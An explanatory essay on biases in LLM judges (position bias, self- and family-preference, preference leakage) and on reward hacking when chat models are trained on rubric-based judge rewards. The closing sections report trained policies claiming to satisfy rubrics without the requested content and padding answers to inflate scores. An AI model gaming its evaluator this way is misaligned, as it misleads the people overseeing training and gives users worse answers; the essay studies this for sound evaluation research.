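In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then asked LLM judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times on 65% of questions, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. This was a hard test, since even people couldn't always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdicts were consistent 98.8% of the time.

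GPT-3.5 mostly favoured the first answer in this test, although Wang and colleagues had found the opposite with a different prompt. The direction of the bias can therefore change with the prompt, so a developer can't measure it once and subtract it from later results.

### A simple model of the remedy

Suppose that a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on a share b of prompts. On the rest, it prefers model A's answer with probability q. Model A's expected win rate is then:

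A always first: b + (1 − b)q

A always second: (1 − b)q

Random order: b/2 + (1 − b)q = 0.5 + (1 − b)(q − 0.5)

With b = 0.40 and q = 0.65, model A wins 79% of the time if its answer always comes first and only 39% if it always comes second. A developer could make either model look better just by choosing the order. With random order, A wins 59% of the time.

Randomising turns position bias into random error that affects both models equally. When the judge follows position, about half the time it picks the answer it would otherwise have rejected, so following position in 40% of comparisons has the same effect as a 20% error rate. Model A still leads, but its win rate falls from 15 points above an even split to 9. This may be one reason Llama 2-Chat's lead was smaller when GPT-4 was the judge.

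A developer who uses random order can also estimate b without any extra judgements. In the example, A's win rate is 79% on the prompts where it came first and 39% on those where it came second, so b is 40 points. Putting each model first on exactly half the prompts, instead of tossing a coin for each one, reduces the variance of the win rate by about 17% in this example with the same number of judgements.

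### One order or both?

A developer can instead judge every pair in both orders. Two common ways to combine the verdicts are to average them, or to count a win only if the same answer wins both times and call a reversal a tie. Zheng and colleagues used the second method, which they called conservative. They described randomising the order as more aggressive but effective at a large scale.

If the judge must pick A or B, and a tie counts as half a win, both methods give the same win rate, because a reversal adds half a win to each model under either one. The results differ when the developer drops ties, as Meta did in its GPT-4 comparison.

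The table applies the example to each procedure, assuming that the judge's underlying preference on a prompt stays the same between calls. Model A then wins in both orders on 39% of prompts, B wins in both on 21%, and the verdict reverses on 40%. The last column divides A's lead over 50% by the standard error, so a higher number means stronger evidence that A is better.

| Procedure | Prompts | Judge calls | A's win rate | Standard error | Lead ÷ standard error |
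|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random order | 1,000 | 1,000 | 59% | 1.6 points | 5.8 |
| One random order | 2,000 | 2,000 | 59% | 1.1 points | 8.2 |
| Both orders, averaged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59% | 1.2 points | 7.6 |
| Both orders, reversals worth half a win | 1,000 | 2,000 | 59% | 1.2 points | 7.6 |
| Both orders, reversals dropped | 1,000 | 2,000 | 65% | 1.9 points | 7.7 |

Judging 2,000 prompts once gives slightly stronger evidence than judging 1,000 prompts in both orders, and takes the same number of calls, so adding prompts is usually better for a developer who has plenty. Judging both orders makes more sense when prompts are scarce, as on an 80-question benchmark, or when the developer wants to know which verdicts depend on position. At Lambert's prices, judging 1,000 prompts a second time costs under $10.

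Dropping reversals gives A a win rate of 65%. That figure is right if the judge followed position despite real differences between the answers, and those differences favour A as often as they do in the other pairs. If the answers in the reversed pairs were equally good, A deserves only half of those pairs and the correct figure is 59%. A developer can tell these cases apart only by asking people to judge some of the reversed pairs.

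When the judge gives scores instead of just picking a winner, averaging them across both orders keeps more information. Suppose a judge scores A at 9 and B at 7 in one order, then A at 7 and B at 8 in the other. The conservative rule calls a tie because the winner changes, but A is ahead on average by 8 to 7.5. Wang and colleagues averaged scores this way, using six evaluations per question. GPT-4 matched the human majority 62.5% of the time with three evaluations in each order, compared with 60.9% with all six in one order, a difference of only about one question in 80. With ChatGPT as the judge, agreement rose from 55.6% to 58.8%.

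Counting reversals as ties can lower accuracy when someone needs a verdict on each pair. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested the rule with five judges on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Accuracy fell for all five, and GPT-4o's fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Part of the drop occurs because a tie is always wrong on this benchmark, while a guess is right half the time. On MT-Bench, where people sometimes choose a tie, the rule raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

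Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, lowered a Qwen judge's sampling temperature, which makes a model's output less random. The judge then gave more consistent verdicts when they repeated a prompt, but more ties when they combined its votes from both answer orders.

For example, a judge might pick the better answer 95% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, so that it favours the better answer overall. If a lower temperature makes the judge always choose its more likely verdict, it will pick the better answer only when that answer comes first, and every pair judged in both orders will end in a tie. In the experiment, breaking ties with a coin toss instead of counting them as abstentions changed the estimated effect of lower temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points.

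### How often verdicts reverse now

Position bias is still severe in some judges. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of judges from four open-weight model families released in 2024. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs across the panel. The rate was 78.8% for the Gemma judge, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

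Some reversals would happen even without position bias, because a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p each time, regardless of order, the two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so inconsistency of this kind can't produce a reversal rate above 50%. Gemma's rate of 78.8% is far above that limit. It fits a judge that picks the first answer about 88% of the time, whatever the answers say. For Llama and Qwen, the reversal rate alone can't separate position bias from ordinary inconsistency.

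Stronger judges do much better on standard benchmarks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how often a swap changed the verdict, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off or kept short where possible. These are some of their results:

| Judge | Changed verdicts on MT-Bench | Changed verdicts on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |
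| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, scoring 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself on repeated runs. A developer who only repeats the same prompts could easily mistake this consistency for reliability.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff reported in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) that LLM judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Eight decision models, the newer type of evaluator that includes Jev, all changed theirs.

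These low rates may not hold for two versions of the same chat model, whose answers are often close in quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found position bias mostly on close pairs. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), which had judges compare finance queries, swapping the order changed 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's least confident verdicts but 2% of its most confident ones.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles. The summaries in each pair were similar in length and very similar in content. When the judges had to choose a winner, reversal rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The team didn't test the strongest judges of 2026, but its results suggest that developers should measure reversals on their own pairs instead of relying on a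 benchmark figure.

The favoured position also depended on the prompt's layout. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before both and the second when it came after them. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second of two summaries. Randomising works in either case because the developer doesn't need to know which position the judge favours.

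Better prompts can reduce the number of reversals. Zarei and colleagues cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting judges answer "equal" and having them reflect on each criterion before deciding. In Soumik's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 produced ties 32.8% of the time under the conservative rule with a minimal prompt, but 12.5% when the prompt asked for scores on five criteria and step-by-step reasoning.

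### Why shuffling can't remove a preference for style or lineage

A typical reward model scores each answer separately, so it has no position bias. Swapping the answers changes neither score, and the same answer wins. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out of their study partly for this reason, since five of their nine bias tests change the order of the answers or refer to them by label.

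An LLM judge that grades one answer at a time also can't be biased by the order of answers. But *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of items in a grading rubric can affect the result.

Meta's shuffling therefore dealt with a problem that came with the switch to GPT-4. It could not have corrected a preference for Llama 2-Chat's answers, whichever judge Meta used.

In the simple model above, the judge prefers A's answer on 65% of the prompts where position doesn't decide the verdict, and the calculation is the same whatever the reason for that preference. If the two chat models are equally good and the judge just likes A's bulleted lists, random order still gives A a win rate of 59%. Judging each pair in both orders also gives 59%, and dropping the pairs where the verdict reverses raises it to 65%.

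Soumik measured judges' preference for formatting with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The style score was the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Judging each pair in both orders, and counting it as a tie if the verdict reversed, changed the scores by no more than 0.06. Two human annotators preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

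Soumik's judges had position scores of at most 0.04, but that test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognise as a tie. The style scores are therefore better evidence that style bias remains after the answers are swapped than the position scores are that position bias has disappeared.

Removing a style preference requires changing the answers or the judge. Zarei and colleagues presented every pair of summaries in both orders, and the longer summary still won about 74% of decided pairs. When they made all the summaries meet a length limit, that share fell to 57%. A developer can't remove lineage from an answer in the same way. In Awuni and colleagues' panel, judges still gave answers from their own model family 6.7 points more support after the team averaged both orders.

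## Is a judge from another developer neutral?

A judge from another developer is not entirely neutral. It avoids many of the in-house reward model's biases, but it has its own, and some of them favour models related to it.

Nobody trained the policy to raise an outside judge's scores, so the judge is not especially likely to overrate the habits that the in-house reward model encouraged. It also has a different base model, so it is less likely to have the same gaps in knowledge as the policy. Most of the offset that training builds up should therefore disappear when an outside judge compares the same answers. Biases that both judges share, such as a bias toward long answers, will remain.

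The strongest outside judges usually come from companies that have their own chat models. A developer that wants to know whether it has caught up with such a company may end up using one of that company's models as the judge.

### Early evidence of self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2-Chat model summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. All three tended to favour their own. The team could detect this without human verdicts, because two unbiased judges should agree about which of them writes better. If GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 should prefer its own only 30%, but for each pair of models the two figures added up to more than 100%.

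The models could also recognise their own writing to some extent. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those written by people and the other two models 73.5% of the time. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' self-preference rose along with their accuracy. The team took this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

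Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation, that judges overrate text that is predictable to them. They measured predictability with perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words of a text. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and the difference was about as large when another model had written the answer. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it, so self-preference could be a by-product of familiarity. If so, a judge should also favour answers from closely related models that write in a similar way. Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test this explanation on GPT-4 because they couldn't obtain its perplexity values.

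### When the judge's own answers are better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Wataoka and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. They reported the difference, 0.520, as GPT-4's bias.

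But an unbiased judge could produce a gap this large, because single votes are noisy and voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs. Suppose most people would prefer GPT-4's answer in 95% of pairs, and a single vote matches the majority 90% of the time. Then 14% of votes would go against GPT-4, even though most people would prefer its answer in about two-thirds of those cases. A judge that always sided with the majority would agree with 99% of the votes for GPT-4 and only 32% of the votes against it. By this measure, its bias would be 0.67.

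Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate self-preference from uncertainty. A judge that gets a question wrong may also be bad at telling right answers to it from wrong ones, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it is uncertain. They took pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse and measured the probability that the judge voted for it. They then replaced that answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured again. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

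Across all their tests, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported. The results differed by task:

| Judge | Task | Support for its own wrong answers | Extra support compared with other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
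| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |

On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, self-preference fell by about 99% on average and remained statistically significant for only 2 of 11 judges. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, it remained significant for 7 of 11. Larger models tended to retain more of their self-preference, but they made few mistakes to study. The MATH500 figure for Qwen2.5 72B, for example, comes from just 20 questions.

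The team also repeated the news summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were better. GPT-4 supported its own worse summaries 18 to 23 points less than it supported other models' worse summaries. The 2024 evidence against GPT-4 is therefore weaker than it first appeared. But the replacement answers could come from the judge's own family, so the control may also have removed some family preference.

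Other attempts to hold quality constant have given mixed results. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers that two other LLM judges had scored as nearly equal. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43% for comparisons between other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%.

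*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models favoured their own answers. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen team, answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. Every model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places.

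Part of this difference could reflect skill, as in the comparison of reward models by Malik and colleagues. If a model can identify a drug interaction that the others miss, it will mention the interaction in its answer and then correctly rank that answer higher.

Judges seem to respond more to familiar writing than to familiar choices, although the evidence here comes from one unusual task and can't settle the question. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models wrote no text. Each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences, and the models then scored one another's selections. No self-preference remained after the team adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The selections were still distinctive enough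 that, about half the time, a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made one.

### A panel of four model families

A developer using an outside judge needs to know about family preference as well as self-preference, because the judge and the competing model will often be different models from the same company. Awuni and colleagues used a panel of four open-weight families to study answer order, but they designed it mainly to measure family preference.

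The families were Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. On each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared all six possible pairs of families' answers in both orders:

194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgements

No judge assessed its own answers. A family's support from a judge is the share of comparisons it wins with that judge, counting a reversed verdict as half a win.

The gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others can reflect differences in answer quality as well as family preference. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other three families an average of 0.460, a difference of 0.160. Qwen also wrote the best answers on the panel, so a neutral judge would have given them more support too.

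Awuni and colleagues instead compared the scores that different judges gave the same model family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, and the other three judges gave them an average of 0.544, so the Qwen judge's extra support, or lift, was 0.076. The remaining 0.084 of the original difference came from the quality of Qwen's answers.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift | Naive figure |
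|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | about 0.06 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | about 0.06 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The naive measure makes the opposite error with Yi. Yi's answers were the weakest, so its judge appeared neutral, but its lift was the same as Qwen's. The naive figures mostly measured which family wrote best. Across the panel, they correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers.

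The average lift was 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. This implies a difference of about 5 points between a related judge's result and an unrelated judge's, if a related judge shifts the win rate toward its own family by the same amount, δ, for every family. When Qwen meets Yi, for example, the Qwen judge shifts the win rate by δ toward Qwen, the Yi judge shifts it by δ toward Yi, and the other two judges don't shift it. The three judges from outside Qwen's family therefore shift it by an average of δ/3 toward Yi, so the measured lift is δ + δ/3, or 4δ/3. A lift of 6.7 points then gives a δ of about 5 points.

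This could be an underestimate, because more than half of the verdicts reversed when the answers were swapped, and those count as ties regardless of any family preference the judge has. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. But these pairs aren't a fair sample, and some judges contributed many more of them than others.

Quality differences don't seem to explain the lift. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs, and adding their verdicts to the statistical analysis barely changed the family effect.

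Familiarity may explain much of this preference. On average, a judge gave each word fragment in an answer from its own family a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for answers from other families. Having a judge from the same family raised an answer's odds of winning by about 35% before the team adjusted for this difference and by about 12% afterwards, a 61% drop in the underlying coefficient. This fits the explanation from Wataoka and colleagues, but it doesn't show that predictability causes the preference. If the judge and the model that wrote the answer were trained on similar data, that could make the answer both easier for the judge to predict and closer to what the judge rates highly.

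The panel used models from 2024 and open-ended English prompts, so 5 points is a rough guide to the size of the problem. The method can be used more widely to show whether one judge favours a model more than other judges do, but it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

### Indirect ties

A judge can favour another developer's model if the judge helped to make that model's training data. Developers often train small models on answers written by a stronger one, and the small model picks up the stronger model's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this bias its name.

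They trained copies of the same base model on 30,000 answers each, written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. They then compared the trained copies, called students, in pairs, using the models that had taught them as judges. If a student's win rate is a with its own teacher as judge and b with the other student's teacher, its leakage score is:

(a − b) / (a + b)

The team averaged the scores of the two students in each pair. Like the lift in the four-family panel, the average compares different judges on the same answers. For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% means each wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other student's teacher is.

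| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data-writing model had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

These scores all come from a single pair of student models, one taught by GPT-4o and the other by Gemini. When the team paired a student of GPT-4o with a student of Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the models involved.

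The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers the student had written, which is closer to how RLHF uses a judge. The teachers were poor at recognising their students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. A judge can therefore favour a model whose style resembles its own even if it can't recognise that model's answers.

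Developers rarely disclose all of their training data, so outsiders often can't check for this kind of tie.

Judges can also favour models that make the same mistakes as they do, even when there is no known link between them. A judge that has learned a false statement as true will tend to mark answers containing it as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the official answers. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

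To measure similarity, the team needed to separate shared mistakes from the agreement that any two accurate models would have. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The basic formula is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and using the probabilities the models gave to each option.

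All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After the team controlled for the accuracy of the judged models, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65. The team also found that the mistakes of more capable models were becoming more alike. Choosing a judge from another company may therefore give a developer less independence than it expects.

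### Mixed panels and other remedies

Averaging the verdicts of judges from several developers reduces the bias. If one of three judges is related to a competitor and this shifts its own result by 5 points, the average shifts by 1.7 points. Leaving out judges related to either model is better, if enough good judges remain. Using one judge related to each model removes the bias only if both favor their related models equally, but the lifts in the four-family panel ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

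The choice of judges can change which model wins. Awuni and colleagues found that when one judge on a panel shared a family with one of the models, 18.5% of the results differed from those of a balanced panel. Family preference does not explain all of that difference, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed up to 13.4% of results.

Mixed panels do less for errors that most judges share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a nine-judge panel on items with known labels and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the judges' errors. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative, where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation:

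effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that the median verdict of several judges did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven sets of tasks. A mixed panel is therefore useful mainly for diluting each judge's preference for its own model family, and a developer shouldn't expect it to be much more accurate than its best member.

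Hiding the models' names is easy and sensible. Chae and colleagues told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Average scores were about 4.9 out of 7 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. But when Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' real names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Hiding names avoids both effects, but the judge can still respond to the style of the answers.

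Warning the judge about its bias doesn't seem to help. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a warning in the prompt corrected none of the cases in which a small Llama judge had wrongly preferred its own summary. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the judge's internal activations, corrected up to 97% of those cases, but the most effective versions also overturned 47% to 93% of the verdicts in which the judge had rightly preferred its own summary. Steering also requires access to the judge's internals, which developers don't have when they rent a competitor's model.

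Changing the judge's task has been more useful. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took the majority verdict. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% among the judges that had been strongly biased. Li and colleagues had more success with a correction based on a separate set of examples. They measured how often GPT-4 wrongly favoured models trained on its own family's answers, minus how often it wrongly favoured the other model. The correction reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3 percentage points, while with a warning in the prompt it was 18.3.

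### GPT-4 as the judge of ChatGPT

OpenAI built both GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so GPT-4 was an outside judge for Llama 2-Chat but not for ChatGPT. Touvron and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 "should be more neutral" than Meta's own reward models. That is probably true, but GPT-4 could still have favoured ChatGPT. If it did, its bias caused part of the drop in Llama 2-Chat's win rate, and the drop overstates the reward models' bias.

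The invented figures below show why the gap between two judges isn't enough to determine whether a judge from another developer is neutral. In every row, Llama 2-Chat has a win rate of 70% when judged by the reward models and 60% when judged by GPT-4.

| Win rate from an unbiased judge | Reward models' bias | GPT-4's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5 points toward Llama 2-Chat | 5 points toward ChatGPT |
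| 60% | 10 points toward Llama 2-Chat | None |
| 55% | 15 points toward Llama 2-Chat | 5 points toward Llama 2-Chat |

The last row is possible because GPT-4 could have shared some of the reward models' preferences, such as a preference for longer answers. The gap would then understate the reward models' bias. The table leaves out the effect of random errors.

The available evidence suggests any preference for ChatGPT was modest. GPT-4 was judging a related model's answers, not its own, and the leakage experiments found the weakest effect between different series of the same family. Zheng and colleagues also found that win rates under LLM judges, including GPT-4, closely matched those from human voters for a set of models that included GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave Llama 2-Chat a higher win rate than Meta's human raters did, the opposite of what a strong preference for ChatGPT would produce, although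 the raters saw different prompts.

Meta could have learned more by giving the same answers to a third judge, from neither Meta nor OpenAI, though there were few to choose from in mid-2023. Anthropic's Claude was an obvious candidate, but it would probably have been less reliable than GPT-4. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers, Claude-v1 was much less consistent than GPT-4.

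## When an LLM judge supplies the reward, what does a second judge reveal?

A second judge can reveal where the training judge gives answers undeserved credit. But it will miss any error that both judges make, and if it applies the same criteria, it can't reveal that those criteria are poor.

Developers now often train chat models directly on the verdicts of an LLM judge, which checks each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that prompt. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, call this a standard method for tasks where no program can check the answer. If a developer then uses the same judge and rubric to evaluate the trained model, the problem Meta had with its reward models returns.

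### How a rubric becomes a reward

The judge decides whether each criterion holds, and a formula combines the verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this version:

reward = (weight of desirable features present + weight of undesirable features absent) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for telling the reader to call an ambulance, 2 for listing warning signs, 1 for clear language and 2 for not recommending a needless test. An answer that omits the ambulance advice but meets the other criteria scores 5 out of 10, a reward of 0.5.

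A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's single score, because the developer can see which criteria the judge credited. But rubric scores can stop distinguishing between answers. Late in one training run in *OPD Before RL* (2026), the judge gave all eight answers full marks on 41.2% of prompts. The model's answers also increasingly included claims to satisfy the rubric when the requested explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes scored them highly anyway.

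### Training on a weak judge and on a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained copies of a small Qwen chat model on medical and science questions. In each field, one copy got its rewards from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, and another from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The other training settings were identical.

A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its verdicts played no part in training. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judges, so any difference in scores came from the judges. On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

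Every 25 training steps, the team looked for criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not 25 steps earlier. They then calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 40 and the whole panel rejects criteria with a weight of 26, the rate is 65%.

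| Field | Training judge | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

These rates cover only newly credited criteria, so they don't mean that 65% of all the credit was false. Judges mark borderline criteria inconsistently, so some of them appear among the newly credited criteria at every check. When real learning slows, borderline criteria make up a larger share of the new credit, and the rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting the judge more.

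The panel's scores are better evidence that training stopped helping. For the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450. The score GPT-4o-mini gave the policy peaked at the end of training.

The team also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy trained on the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. That is a loss of about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports 25%. The policy trained on the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and ended at 31.6%.

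The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, so when the panel rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave, it is hard to know which is right. There is better reason to trust the panel over GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

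Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, accepted claims that were implied but not stated, or mistook a related point for the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge, but in nearly the same proportions. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors without changing their direction.

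### When the criteria are at fault

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the medical policy trained on GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

The rubrics help explain the reversal. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and 9% to criteria that rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Training nearly tripled the length of the answers. Judging without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy 1.1 points higher for completeness on a 7-point scale, but 0.9 points lower for factual correctness and 2.9 points lower for conciseness. A more accurate judge with the same rubric would not have exposed this problem, because it would still have rewarded the extra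 material.

The judges without the rubric still had criteria. Their prompt covered conciseness and relevance, and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. No people compared the two models' answers. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench, whose criteria put more weight on avoiding faults. The trained policy's overall rating there was 0.24 points below the original's, compared with 1.02 on the team's own prompts.

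*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a clinical study, separates the effect of the criteria from that of the judge more cleanly. It trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics and used one judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to score it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. After training, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria written for each question, which resemble the training rubrics, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on more general physician criteria held out from training. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in a long text.

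The study attributes the problem more to how the formula adds up the criteria than to their wording. In a weighted sum, points for easy criteria can make up for missing an essential one, as in the chest-pain example. The study tested this before training by editing the original model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A developer can easily run this test on any rubric.

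Grouping the same criteria, so that a group counted only if all of its criteria were met, raised the held-out score after training from 26.0 to 34.9. But adding a single criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised it almost as much, to 34.2. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the rubrics leave out important faults, although the added criterion closely resembles the held-out ones. Both explanations are probably partly right, since neither change brought the score near the original model's 54.1.

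*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training, arguing that remedies applied during training leave the defects in place.

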